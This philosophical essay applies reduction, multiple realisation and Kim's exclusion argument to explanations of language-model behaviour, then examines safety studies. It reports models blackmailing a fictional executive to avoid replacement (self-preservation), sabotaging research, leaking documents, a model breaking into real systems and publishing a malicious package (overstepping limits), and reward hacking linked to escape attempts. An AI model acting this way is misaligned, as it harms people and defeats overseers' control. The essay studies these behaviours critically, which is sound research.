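Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that a deduction from physics can be a poor explanation. He imagined a rigid board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A solid cube slightly less than an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could calculate every possible path of the cube's atoms and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this deduction was either no explanation or a terrible one. The useful facts are that the cube and the board are rigid and that the cube's face is wider from corner to corner than the round hole. These facts would also explain why a cube made of another rigid material did not fit.

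Reductionists can reply that the atoms explain why the cube is rigid, and at what temperature it would soften enough to squeeze through. Putnam's example shows that a deduction can obscure the facts that make the difference, but not that geometry is independent of atoms. A complete record of the multiplications and additions behind the muffin recipe would also obscure such facts. It would entail that the model was likely to produce those words, but nobody could learn from it why the model writes bad code and also gives malicious advice about marriage.

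Putnam had already argued in 1967 that a psychological state need not correspond to any one physical state. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. This is multiple realisation, in which different lower-level mechanisms produce the same higher-level pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how Jerry Fodor used this idea against Nagel's model in 1974. A bridge law for pain would have to take the form "a creature is in pain if and only if it is in human brain state A, or octopus state B, or…", and Fodor doubted that such a list would appear in any law of physics. He accepted that each particular pain is some physical event, and denied only that the categories of psychology match the categories of physics.

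Zenon Pylyshyn added an argument about prediction, using the example of an American pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and presses 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends can predict that the next digit will be another 1. A physiologist who tracked only nerves and muscles would miss this regularity, because people can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and press a button in many physically different ways. The persona explanation would have the same advantage if it let researchers predict what a malicious character would do in several models with different internal mechanisms.

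Some reductionists answered that Nagel's account requires only one-way links, such as "if a human is in brain state A, that human is in pain", and that multiple realisation is no obstacle to these. But Nagel warned in a footnote that one-way links will not, in general, allow scientists to deduce the higher-level theory. This matters for steering because when researchers turn a feature up and a malicious character appears, they have evidence for a one-way link from the feature to the character, but they have not yet shown that the character never appears without the feature.

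Jaegwon Kim conceded that multiple realisation rules out a general reduction of psychology and proposed local reductions instead. A local bridge law has the form "if a creature has structure S, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P". Humans would have one such law for pain and octopuses another. David Lewis had made a similar point in 1969 using a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if one is about this week and the other about last week. Temperature, the standard example of successful reduction, also reduces locally. In a gas it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate, it is a different quantity, and a vacuum can have a temperature although it contains no molecules.

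For a language model, the structure in a local bridge law could be as narrow as one set of parameters, so different models could have different laws for the same persona. The higher-level category may then split into several. Kim compared pain to jade, a name that covers two different minerals, and saw no reason to expect a law about human pain to hold for Martians with differently wired brains. Ned Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, replied with the example of rigidity. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, and they break differently, but both obey the same laws of motion as long as they stay rigid.

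Personas could resemble either jade, which is two different minerals under one name, or rigidity, which materials with different structures share. If regularities about malicious characters in one model fail in the next, the word "persona" covers unrelated things, and explanations specific to each model should replace the persona explanation. If the regularities hold despite different internals, a description of each model's internals would leave out what the models share. Experiments have to settle which is the case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* says the same of such claims in general, noting that scientists could have discovered that all memory has one kind of neural basis, or that water has several kinds of chemical basis.

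### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's best-known argument concerns which properties of a cause bring about its effect, and it doesn't require anyone to carry out a derivation. In an example Block uses, a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, whatever the words mean. Kim worried that mental properties might all be like the meaning of the words. The table below sets out four of his premises for a person who reaches for a drink, with counterparts for a language model.

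| Premise | Thirst and the brain | Persona and the network |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Thirst makes the person's hand move | The malicious persona makes harmful words more likely |
| Dependence | The state of the brain fixes whether the person is thirsty | The numbers in the network fix which persona the model portrays |
| Distinctness | Thirst is not the same thing as that brain state | The persona is not the same thing as activity along a direction |
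| Closure | Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause | The network's arithmetic suffices for the probability of every word |

A fifth premise, exclusion, is that an event with one sufficient cause has no separate cause occurring at the same time as the first, except by coincidence, as when two bullets strike a victim at the same moment. Kim's last premise is that mental and physical causes do not coincide in this way every time someone acts.

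The brain state is already sufficient for the movement of the hand, so by exclusion thirst can't also cause it. Kim argues that one thought can cause another only by producing the brain state on which the second thought depends, and that brain state also already has a sufficient physical cause. We must therefore give up either efficacy, in which case thirst has no effects, or distinctness, in which case thirst is identical to something physical. For a model, the corresponding choice would be between a persona that has no effects and a persona that is identical to something in the activations.

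The closure premise is easier to defend for networks than for brains. Anyone with a network's parameters can recompute the probability of each token and confirm that no step in the calculation is labelled "malice", whereas nobody can trace every physical cause of a hand movement. Objectors have concentrated on the exclusion premise instead.

Kim defended exclusion by asking what would happen if thirst occurred without its brain state. If the person's hand still moved, a physical event would have a cause but no physical cause, which would violate closure. Block objects that Kim has picked the wrong alternative, because when one physical basis is missing, the most likely alternative is often another physical basis. If Cain had eaten different but chemically identical food for ten years before he killed Abel, his body would have contained different molecules, but the strangling would still have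 caused Abel's death.

Stephen Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, accepts the exclusion principle for causes that are wholly separate. In his example, a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel points at his town at dawn and imagines he is ordering it to wake. The clocks would have rung without him, so his gestures are irrelevant. But the principle fails when one candidate cause is included in the other. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and no others. When she pecks at a scarlet target, the scarlet colour guarantees the peck, but it would be absurd to conclude that the redness made no difference, because being scarlet includes being red.

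Yablo thinks that redness is the better candidate. One possible cause, x, "screens off" another, y, if the effect would still have occurred with x but without y. Redness screens off scarlet, since Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target too. A cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that no less specific version of the cause screens it off, and it screens off every more specific version. If the fine-tuned model would have recommended the muffins whenever it portrayed a malicious character, whatever the exact activations, then the persona is more proportional to the advice than the activations are. The principle can also count against a persona explanation. If someone describes the character as a malicious nineteenth-century poisoner, but malice alone would have produced the same advice, the rest of the description is excess detail, just as scarlet is.

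This reply assumes that mental states are related to brain states as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that they are not, partly because a specific property such as a shade should fall under only one general property of the relevant kind. Activations look even less like shades, since a single set of them can determine both that the model is writing as a villain and that it is writing in English. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* agrees that Yablo's observations prove less than he thought, but uses them to begin a better answer based on contrasts. The target being red rather than green explains why Sophie pecked instead of keeping still, but its being scarlet rather than crimson doesn't explain anything she did.

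In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a reply that concedes more to Kim. In their example, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. The immediate cause is the molecule that struck a weak bond hard enough to break it. The water's temperature didn't break the bond itself, but it made it almost certain that some molecule would. In their terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that suitable electrical events occur without being one of them. A program explanation includes information that the molecular explanation lacks, namely that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed. On this view, a persona could explain an answer without being among its immediate causes, provided that whenever the model portrays this character, some internal state or other raises the probability of harmful words.

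James Woodward's account of causation gives the exclusion premise even less support. For Woodward, X causes Y if changing X, while leaving other causes of Y alone, would change Y. An effect can therefore have several causes, and finding a second does not make the first any less a cause. The "toxic persona" feature and the fine-tuning data both count as causes of the harmful answers, since changing either changes how common those answers are. If changing the data works by making the Assistant less malicious, the Assistant's persona is also a cause.

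Michael Baumgartner pointed out in 2009 that nobody can change a person's thirst while holding the whole brain fixed, so it seems that nobody can change thirst and leave other causes alone. Woodward answered that an experimenter has to hold separate causes fixed, but not the thing that thirst consists in. This seems right, but it makes experiments on personas harder to interpret. A new system prompt may change the persona and also the topic, tone and length of the answers. These are separate causes, so an experimenter must rule them out before attributing the behaviour to the persona.

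Much of the dispute therefore depends on what causation is. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, notes that the most prominent objection to Kim relies on accounts of causation under which his argument fails, such as the view that causing something is just making a difference to it. Corry argues that Kim's argument fails on any account of causation.

### From a direction down to single operations

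Exclusion also leads to what Block calls draining. If the brain state excludes thirst, then the brain's biochemistry excludes the brain state, atomic physics excludes the biochemistry, and so on down to the smallest particles. Physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level. If there is none, every cause has a lower-level one that excludes it, and nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that it is therefore an open question whether cancer ever kills anybody. A court should reject this argument, and Block concludes that we should reject the exclusion premise that leads to it.

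In a neural network we can follow the drain with simple sums. The activity s along a direction v is a weighted sum of the activations h:

s = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

In a toy network with two activations and a direction whose weights are both 1, the activity along that direction is the sum of the activations. It is 4 whether the activations are 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. The activations determine the activity, but different activations can give the same activity, so the two are distinct in the same sense as thirst and its brain state. The multiplications and additions that produced 3 and 1, together with those in the later layers, are enough to determine the probability of every word.

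All of Kim's premises also apply to the next level down. If exclusion rules out the persona because the direction is sufficient for the harmful answers, it also rules out the direction because the individual operations are sufficient for them. The same argument rules out circuits and induction heads. It even rules out the arithmetic, since voltages in a chip are sufficient for the result of each multiplication. Anyone who uses exclusion to replace a persona explanation with a mechanistic one has therefore argued against every mechanistic explanation that interpretability researchers have published.

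Kim's *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* defends the view that identities stop causal powers from draining down to lower levels. If water is H₂O, they have the same causal powers, so water loses none to H₂O. A defender of directions might make the same argument, because activity along a direction is a weighted sum of activations, but nobody has a comparable formula for a persona.

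The difference is real, but the argument still fails. Block's objection to Kim was that many higher-level properties, such as rigidity, have more than one composition and so are not identical to any one of them. Activity of 4 also has more than one composition, since it can come from 3 and 1 or from 1 and 3. If defenders count it as a cause whichever pair produced it, they have accepted a cause with many realisations and can't dismiss the persona for having them. If they insist on the exact pair, they must also deny that the direction is a cause. Researchers understand the direction better than the persona because they have a formula for it, but it doesn't follow that only the direction has effects.

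This point doesn't rule out a local reduction for one model at one time, because such a reduction doesn't rely on exclusion. An example would be the claim that in this copy of GPT-4o, at the end of this fine-tuning run, the model portrays a malicious character if and only if activity of the "toxic persona" feature exceeds some threshold. Suppose experiments support the link, the harmful answers follow from it, and the best account of the match is that persona and feature activity are the same state under two descriptions. The persona then has whatever effects the feature has, so the two don't compete as causes. For that model, the persona explanation would still be true, but it would be redundant in the sense that it cites no additional cause.

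The link could fail even within one network. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a single person's brain might be able to realise the same mental state in radically different ways at a single moment. That is hard to test on people but fairly easy on a language model. Researchers could suppress the feature on prompts about many topics and have readers judge the answers. If the answers on some topics still showed a malicious character, something other than the feature would be realising it there. In later work, Woodward proposed that a higher-level variable may stand in for lower-level ones if, once its value is fixed, their remaining details make no difference to the effect. If the persona rating meets this condition, then among answers with the same rating, knowing the exact activations should not improve predictions of how likely harm is. If it does, the persona description omits something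 relevant.

Researchers would also have to check a local link again after any further training. Such a link answers few of the questions that people ask about personas. For example, they ask why the insecure-code model differs from the control model, whose training examples had users asking for insecure code. The two models have different parameters, and a local reduction of the persona in the first doesn't explain the difference, even when combined with a second local reduction. Researchers still need to explain why the two training sets had such different effects, and the persona explanation offers an answer.

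### Whether a behaviour-only model explains anything

If exclusion fails, a persona can be a cause, but citing it might still explain very little. In Molière's joke, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to put people to sleep. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan think that a purely behavioural model can be empty in the same way, because it describes a system's inputs, outputs and what modifies them, but not the causes inside the system. To rule out such models, they proposed in 2011 that an explanation of how a system does something must map onto some of the parts and activities of its mechanism. They didn't demand every detail, or claim that more detail always makes an explanation better.

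Woodward and Michael Rescorla objected that the requirement would disqualify good science. The gas law describes no molecules, yet it explains why a heated balloon expands. Rescorla made the same case for models in psychology that treat perception as a statistical inference from past experience and the light on the retina. These models predict how a person's judgement would change if the light or the past experience were different, without describing any neurons.

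Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that the objectors overlook Salmon's distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation. When Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the gas law helps to explain the pop by relating it to an earlier cause, and mechanists accept this. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact more precisely. Similarly, the statistical model of perception can explain why John judged that he saw a green circle, but it can't explain why his visual system approximately follows the rules of probability.

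Whether a persona explanation is informative also depends on the question. If a user asks why the model recommended antifreeze, "because it was portraying a malicious character" gives an earlier cause, and it is informative because it supports further predictions, such as what the model would say about world government. If a researcher asks why this network answers as a malicious character would, the same sentence is a dormitive virtue, since it only restates the behaviour. A persona explanation is suspect when the only evidence for it is the harmful answers it is supposed to explain. In the case of emergent misalignment, the persona explanation has some further support because it also accounts for the control in which users asked for insecure code.

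In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver gave behavioural and functional accounts a more positive role, as sketches of mechanisms with parts left blank for later research to fill in. A psychologist who divides memory into storage and retrieval implies that something in the brain stores memories and something retrieves them. On this reading, the persona explanation sketches a network in which a shared internal state connects bad code with bad advice about marriage, and the "toxic persona" feature is a candidate for that state. The sketch would be wrong if researchers found that the mechanisms for each topic had nothing in common.

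That same year, Daniel Weiskopf denied that every good psychological model is an unfinished description of a mechanism. He argued that these models can explain a capacity even if their parts correspond to no distinct parts of the brain, and that some contain components their creators know to be unreal. In one model of object recognition he discussed, certain links carry signals infinitely fast, which no neuron can do. He thought such a model was still explanatory because it organises the evidence and shows how the capacity would change under different conditions. Requiring every part of a model to match a part of the brain would, in his view, rule out successful explanations.

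The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Siegel and Craver allow that a model of memory may leave out every detail about neurons and still explain how memory works, provided that it captures something of how the real mechanism is organised. They object only when the model's components are not meant to correspond to anything in the brain. The disagreement is smaller still for trained networks, because their working parts need not be in one place. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a capacity into functions and finding what carries out each one, and they expect the answers to include structures spread over many units. A persona could therefore count as a component of the mechanism if it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, even though no single unit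 represents it.

A disagreement would remain if researchers searched thoroughly and found no internal state corresponding to the persona, but the persona account kept predicting the model's answers. Craver would call the account an accurate summary of what needs explaining, while Weiskopf could still call it an explanation. The choice of word matters little for predicting the next answer. It matters more for relying on the persona in untested conditions, because a summary of past behaviour gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue there.

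Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If somebody stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A behavioural explanation could show that the label changed the classification, but not why CLIP relied on the word instead of the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

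The behavioural account can still count as an explanation in Kästner and Crook's case, because they count any information that makes a system less opaque for somebody's purposes as a possible explanation. "CLIP tends to follow written labels" would be enough for a person deciding whether to trust it with a photograph of a labelled apple. Kästner and Crook are more concerned with systems that scan for weapons at airports, where a weakness that nobody has thought of could be dangerous. Taping notes to bags would reveal the tendency to follow labels, but only if somebody thought of trying it, and the discovery that the same neurons respond to words and pictures is a good reason to try.

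## Testing an explanation from training data

A behavioural explanation can be false even if it is informative and no mechanism would make it redundant. Testing a training-data explanation directly means changing the suspected data and training the model again. This is expensive when the data belong to pretraining, so researchers often rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic did so when it tried to explain why Claude models had blackmailed a fictional executive in safety tests.

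### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read the company's emails and send its own. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared this outlook. They also revealed that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers did not tell the model to blackmail Johnson, but they wrote the emails so that honest alternatives looked hopeless. Colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and his superiors were out of reach.

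Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make Claude models misbehave, so these rates don't estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, where Anthropic knew of no such case. The researchers also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair simply because the prompt mentions it.

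In another version, the researchers kept the threat of replacement but gave the model no goal and said that its successor would have the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86 runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed him. These comparisons show which parts of the prompt made a difference, but not why training produced models that respond to such prompts with blackmail.

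### Three hypotheses about the source

A year later, Anthropic researchers took up that question for the Claude 4 models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, began with three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves.

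They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats with a user, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act alone. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. They suggest that it had most likely learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs.

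Part of their evidence came from changing the AI's name in a different test, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, although the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. If safety training had taught the Claude character to misbehave, we would expect the opposite. The result suggests that safety training had improved that character's behaviour in particular, but it doesn't show where the model's expectations about other AIs came from.

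The name might also have affected the model's behaviour by making the scenario look more like a test. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. An experimenter would have to rule out the possibility that some names make the scenario look more like a test than others before attributing the effect to the Claude character.

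Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model. Alignment improved during the run, even in the baseline version, and they took this as evidence against the first two hypotheses. It is stronger evidence against the first than the second, because the run used only environments that target harmlessness, which they had picked as most likely to reduce misalignment. The run therefore could not have revealed harm from training for other capabilities. To test the second hypothesis, they would need to train with and without the suspected environments, a method they describe as routine for such problems.

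The rest of their evidence came from adding training data. One group of experiments measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 began at 22%. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation lowered the average only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses lowered the average to about 3%.

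A dataset of three million tokens produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of temptation transcripts, although it looked much less like the tests. In its conversations, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. The improvement depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the average was 19%.

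Other experiments added documents that resembled pretraining text, including discussions of the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In the best-known result, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The 19% covers only blackmail, so comparing it with the three-test average of 3% would not show that conversations work better than documents. The stories didn't target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which stories are needed. They favour ones that depict good mental health, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

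### What cures a behaviour and what caused it

Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. In the same way, a dataset that reduces blackmail need not be the opposite of the data that produced it. Suppose that a model's tendency to blackmail follows a simple formula:

tendency = a + bE − cG

Here E is the amount of pretraining text about evil AIs, G is the amount of added text about good ones, and a covers everything else. An experiment that adds stories about good AIs changes G and measures c, the effect of G. The claim that stories about evil AIs caused the behaviour is about b, the effect of E, which could be zero even if the added stories worked perfectly.

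Training that reduces a behaviour does not always reveal what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by training on stories, and also by training on conversations containing ethical advice. Misbehaviour also fell faster when they added tool definitions to harmlessness training, although the tasks did not require the tools. If every successful intervention revealed a cause, these results would imply too many causes: bad fiction, a lack of ethical advice and missing tool definitions.

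Their preferred hypothesis is consistent with some of this variety, because a gap in safety training can be filled in many ways. But it combines three claims that need different evidence. The claim that safety training left a gap has good support, since several additions to that training reduced the misbehaviour. The claim that pretraining supplied the tendency has weaker support. Training on documents written like pretraining text improved the model's behaviour in tests the documents didn't describe, and the improvement survived reinforcement learning. If these documents had made no difference, the hypothesis would have been hard to defend.

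These experiments barely test the third claim, that the tendency came specifically from text about evil AIs. A model could also have learned about blackmail from thrillers with human villains, or about resisting replacement from accounts of employees fighting dismissal. Stories about good AIs might help whichever of these was the source. Yet Anthropic publicised this third claim. In a post on X quoted in Futurism's *Blame Game*, it named internet text that portrays AI as evil as the "original source of the behavior" and added that later training "wasn't making it worse".

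### Varying the suspected cause

A direct test has to change the training data. Researchers would pretrain two models in the same way, except that one is trained without the text about evil AIs. They would replace that text with other text so that both models train on the same amount, then give both the same later training and the same blackmail test. Repeating this with several pairs, each with different random starting values, would show how much the results vary by chance. Another model, trained without a similar quantity of text about human blackmailers, would show whether it matters that the villains are AIs.

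Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to running this experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating documents from the rest. For other models, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which AIs behaved either well or badly. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data.

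The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to find out whether any effect would carry over to unfamiliar scenarios. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column gives results on the 2,671 questions after the models had also been trained as assistants, with no character specified in the prompt.

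| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

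Filtering lowered the rate on both sets of questions, so ordinary discussion of AI seems to make these models choose worse actions. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text about evil AIs. Adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training tests that effect more directly. This raised the rate by only six percentage points on the first set of questions and made no difference on the held-out ones.

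Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would score 50%, and the unfiltered model's 45% is close to that. This model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which pulls the score towards 50% because each question appeared with its options in both orders. Some of the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore come from guessing and position bias rather than a stronger preference for misaligned actions. Guessing can't explain the 74% and 68% that Tice and colleagues measured when they added the documents at the end, so these scores are the study's best evidence that training on text about misaligned AIs can make a model favour misaligned actions.

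The table also shows that a remedy's effect can be a poor measure of the harm done by the cause. Adding documents about aligned AIs reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, from 45% to 9%, while removing most discussion of AI reduced them by 14 points. Estimating the harm done by ordinary text from the effect of the added documents would have made it seem more than twice as large.

After assistant training, however, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early. An effect found in a base model may therefore disappear, or even reverse, in the assistant that people use.

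Fiction by itself also did poorly. Public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, were rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion, but these stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. Tice and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and that the more successful documents closely resembled the test. The result doesn't refute an explanation based on science fiction, because the added stories were about good AIs, but it is a reason not to assume that the novels in a small model's training data will determine its choices.

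Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so their error bars show variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs. They also tested the models with multiple-choice questions, not by having them run a company's email. The study shows that text about AI can influence a model's choices, but not whether such text in Claude's training data caused its blackmail. A cheaper test than repeating Claude's pretraining would be to train one copy of an existing base model on stories about evil AIs and another on equally long stories about human blackmailers. Researchers could also try to trace the behaviour to particular training documents.

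### Learned from stories, and done to avoid replacement

Suppose such tests showed that Claude did learn to blackmail from science fiction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) considers a reading on which this would settle the matter. On that reading, the model learned a pattern and the test matched it, so the blackmail is less mysterious than it would be if the model had goals. The article then questions how comforting this is, since Johnson receives the same threat either way. That is a good point about harm, but it doesn't address whether a model that learned the pattern could also have a goal.

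Tracing a behaviour to training data does not rule out explaining it by a purpose. "It learned this from stories" explains how the model acquired a tendency, while "it acted to avoid replacement" concerns what the behaviour depends on now. A chess player may have learned a sacrifice from a book and still play it to win the opponent's queen. Stories about cornered AIs are full of characters who act for a purpose, so a network that had learned to continue such stories well would have learned to produce actions that suit the character's purpose.

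A model has the goal of avoiding replacement, in a modest sense that doesn't require consciousness or desire, if its behaviour depends on whether replacement is likely and on whether acting that way would prevent it. The tests support the first condition for Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed Johnson in 86 runs with the threat alone but in none when both the threat and the goal conflict were absent. For GPT-4.1 the explanation is incomplete, because replacement led to blackmail only when the model also had a goal that its successor would abandon. Avoiding replacement can't be the motive in a separate scenario, where every model sometimes leaked confidential documents to a company that shared its goal, even though Anthropic had assured the models that they would not be replaced.

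An experimenter could test the second kind of dependence by keeping the threat but making blackmail useless, for example by stating that Johnson could not stop the replacement. If the model blackmailed him just as often, the goal explanation would be harder to defend, and the model would seem to be reproducing a familiar scene. If blackmail became rare, the goal explanation would gain support. That result would count against the story explanation only if its defenders had claimed that the model copies the scene regardless of the consequences.

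The two explanations would also conflict if "it acted to avoid replacement" meant that the network had a goal of its own, independent of any character. Such a goal should affect behaviour whatever name the model is given, whereas behaviour learned from stories should vary with the character. The name "Claude" affects research sabotage, which fits learning from stories better, though a goal of the network's own could still contribute. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether later training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

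It is tempting to settle the question by reading the model's reasoning, which often mentions survival. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much such statements matter in four models with downloadable weights. They collected 20 chains of reasoning from each model that ended in blackmail. At each sentence they had the model write the rest again 100 times, and they repeated the process whenever the idea they had removed came back. They then sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and measured the effect of removing the idea with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

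D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i without the idea, and qᵢ is its probability with the sentence. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. For statements about self-preservation, D was only about 0.001 to 0.003, and the idea seldom returned once it had been removed a few times. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that talk of survival is probably rationalisation and doesn't drive the blackmail.

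The experiment weakens the case for treating a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence" as evidence of a motive. It provides less evidence about the effect of the threat of replacement, which stayed in the prompt throughout. The threat could make blackmail more likely whether or not the model mentions survival, and only experiments that remove the threat can measure that effect.

### Describing a behaviour without finding its source

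Anthropic had the same difficulty with stated reasons when Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic at first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September 2026, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

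The new assessment of the Mythos 5 incident attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and most of the evidence comes from varying its inputs. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system, but in the original run the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the point just before the model committed to its plan to upload the package, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replies that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead about as often as before, so its stated belief explains little of what it did. It abandoned its original route only when a message said unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

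The researchers looked for the behaviour's source in training and found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, the rate would probably have risen. The researchers also found some faulty computer tasks in which the model excused reckless acts by saying that the websites were simulated. Such episodes made up only about 0.025% of the total, but a small number of examples can sometimes have broad effects, so these tasks can't be ruled out as a cause.

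The researchers again had a remedy. They took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of alignment environments, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for stopping. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained without these environments, scored about 4.1. Anthropic concludes that leaving them out probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. That would help explain why the released model's reasoning was more biased than it could have been, but not why the midway version's reasoning was biased to begin with.

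In a further experiment, the researchers varied a suspected cause by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The variant carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so. Such training can therefore produce serious misbehaviour. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking also explains why some of its models try to escape from restricted environments more often than others, but has not confirmed this.

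## Testing whether a mechanism carries out the behavioural account

Changing the training data can show where a behaviour came from, but not which steps the trained network uses to produce an answer. Many behavioural explanations imply such steps. For example, "the model repeats the last pronoun it saw" implies that something inside the network carries that pronoun forward to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a mechanism carries out the behavioural account by writing the account's steps as a small causal model and finding the parts of the network that supposedly carry them out. They then change those parts and check whether the effects match the small model's predictions. If they do, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. The behavioural and mechanistic accounts then describe the same process at different levels of detail, and both can be correct.

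### Swapping one intermediate step

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind this test. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules that determine a variable's value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model with a variable for every activation. The high-level model has only a few variables, which a person can understand.

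Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and always outputs their sum. A researcher suspects that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The high-level model for this hypothesis has one intermediate variable, S, and two rules:

S = x + y

output = S + z

The researcher also needs a map from the network to the high-level model. For each high-level variable, the map has a separate group of activations and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. Other activations may be left unassigned. The main claim in this example is that a certain group of activations carries S.

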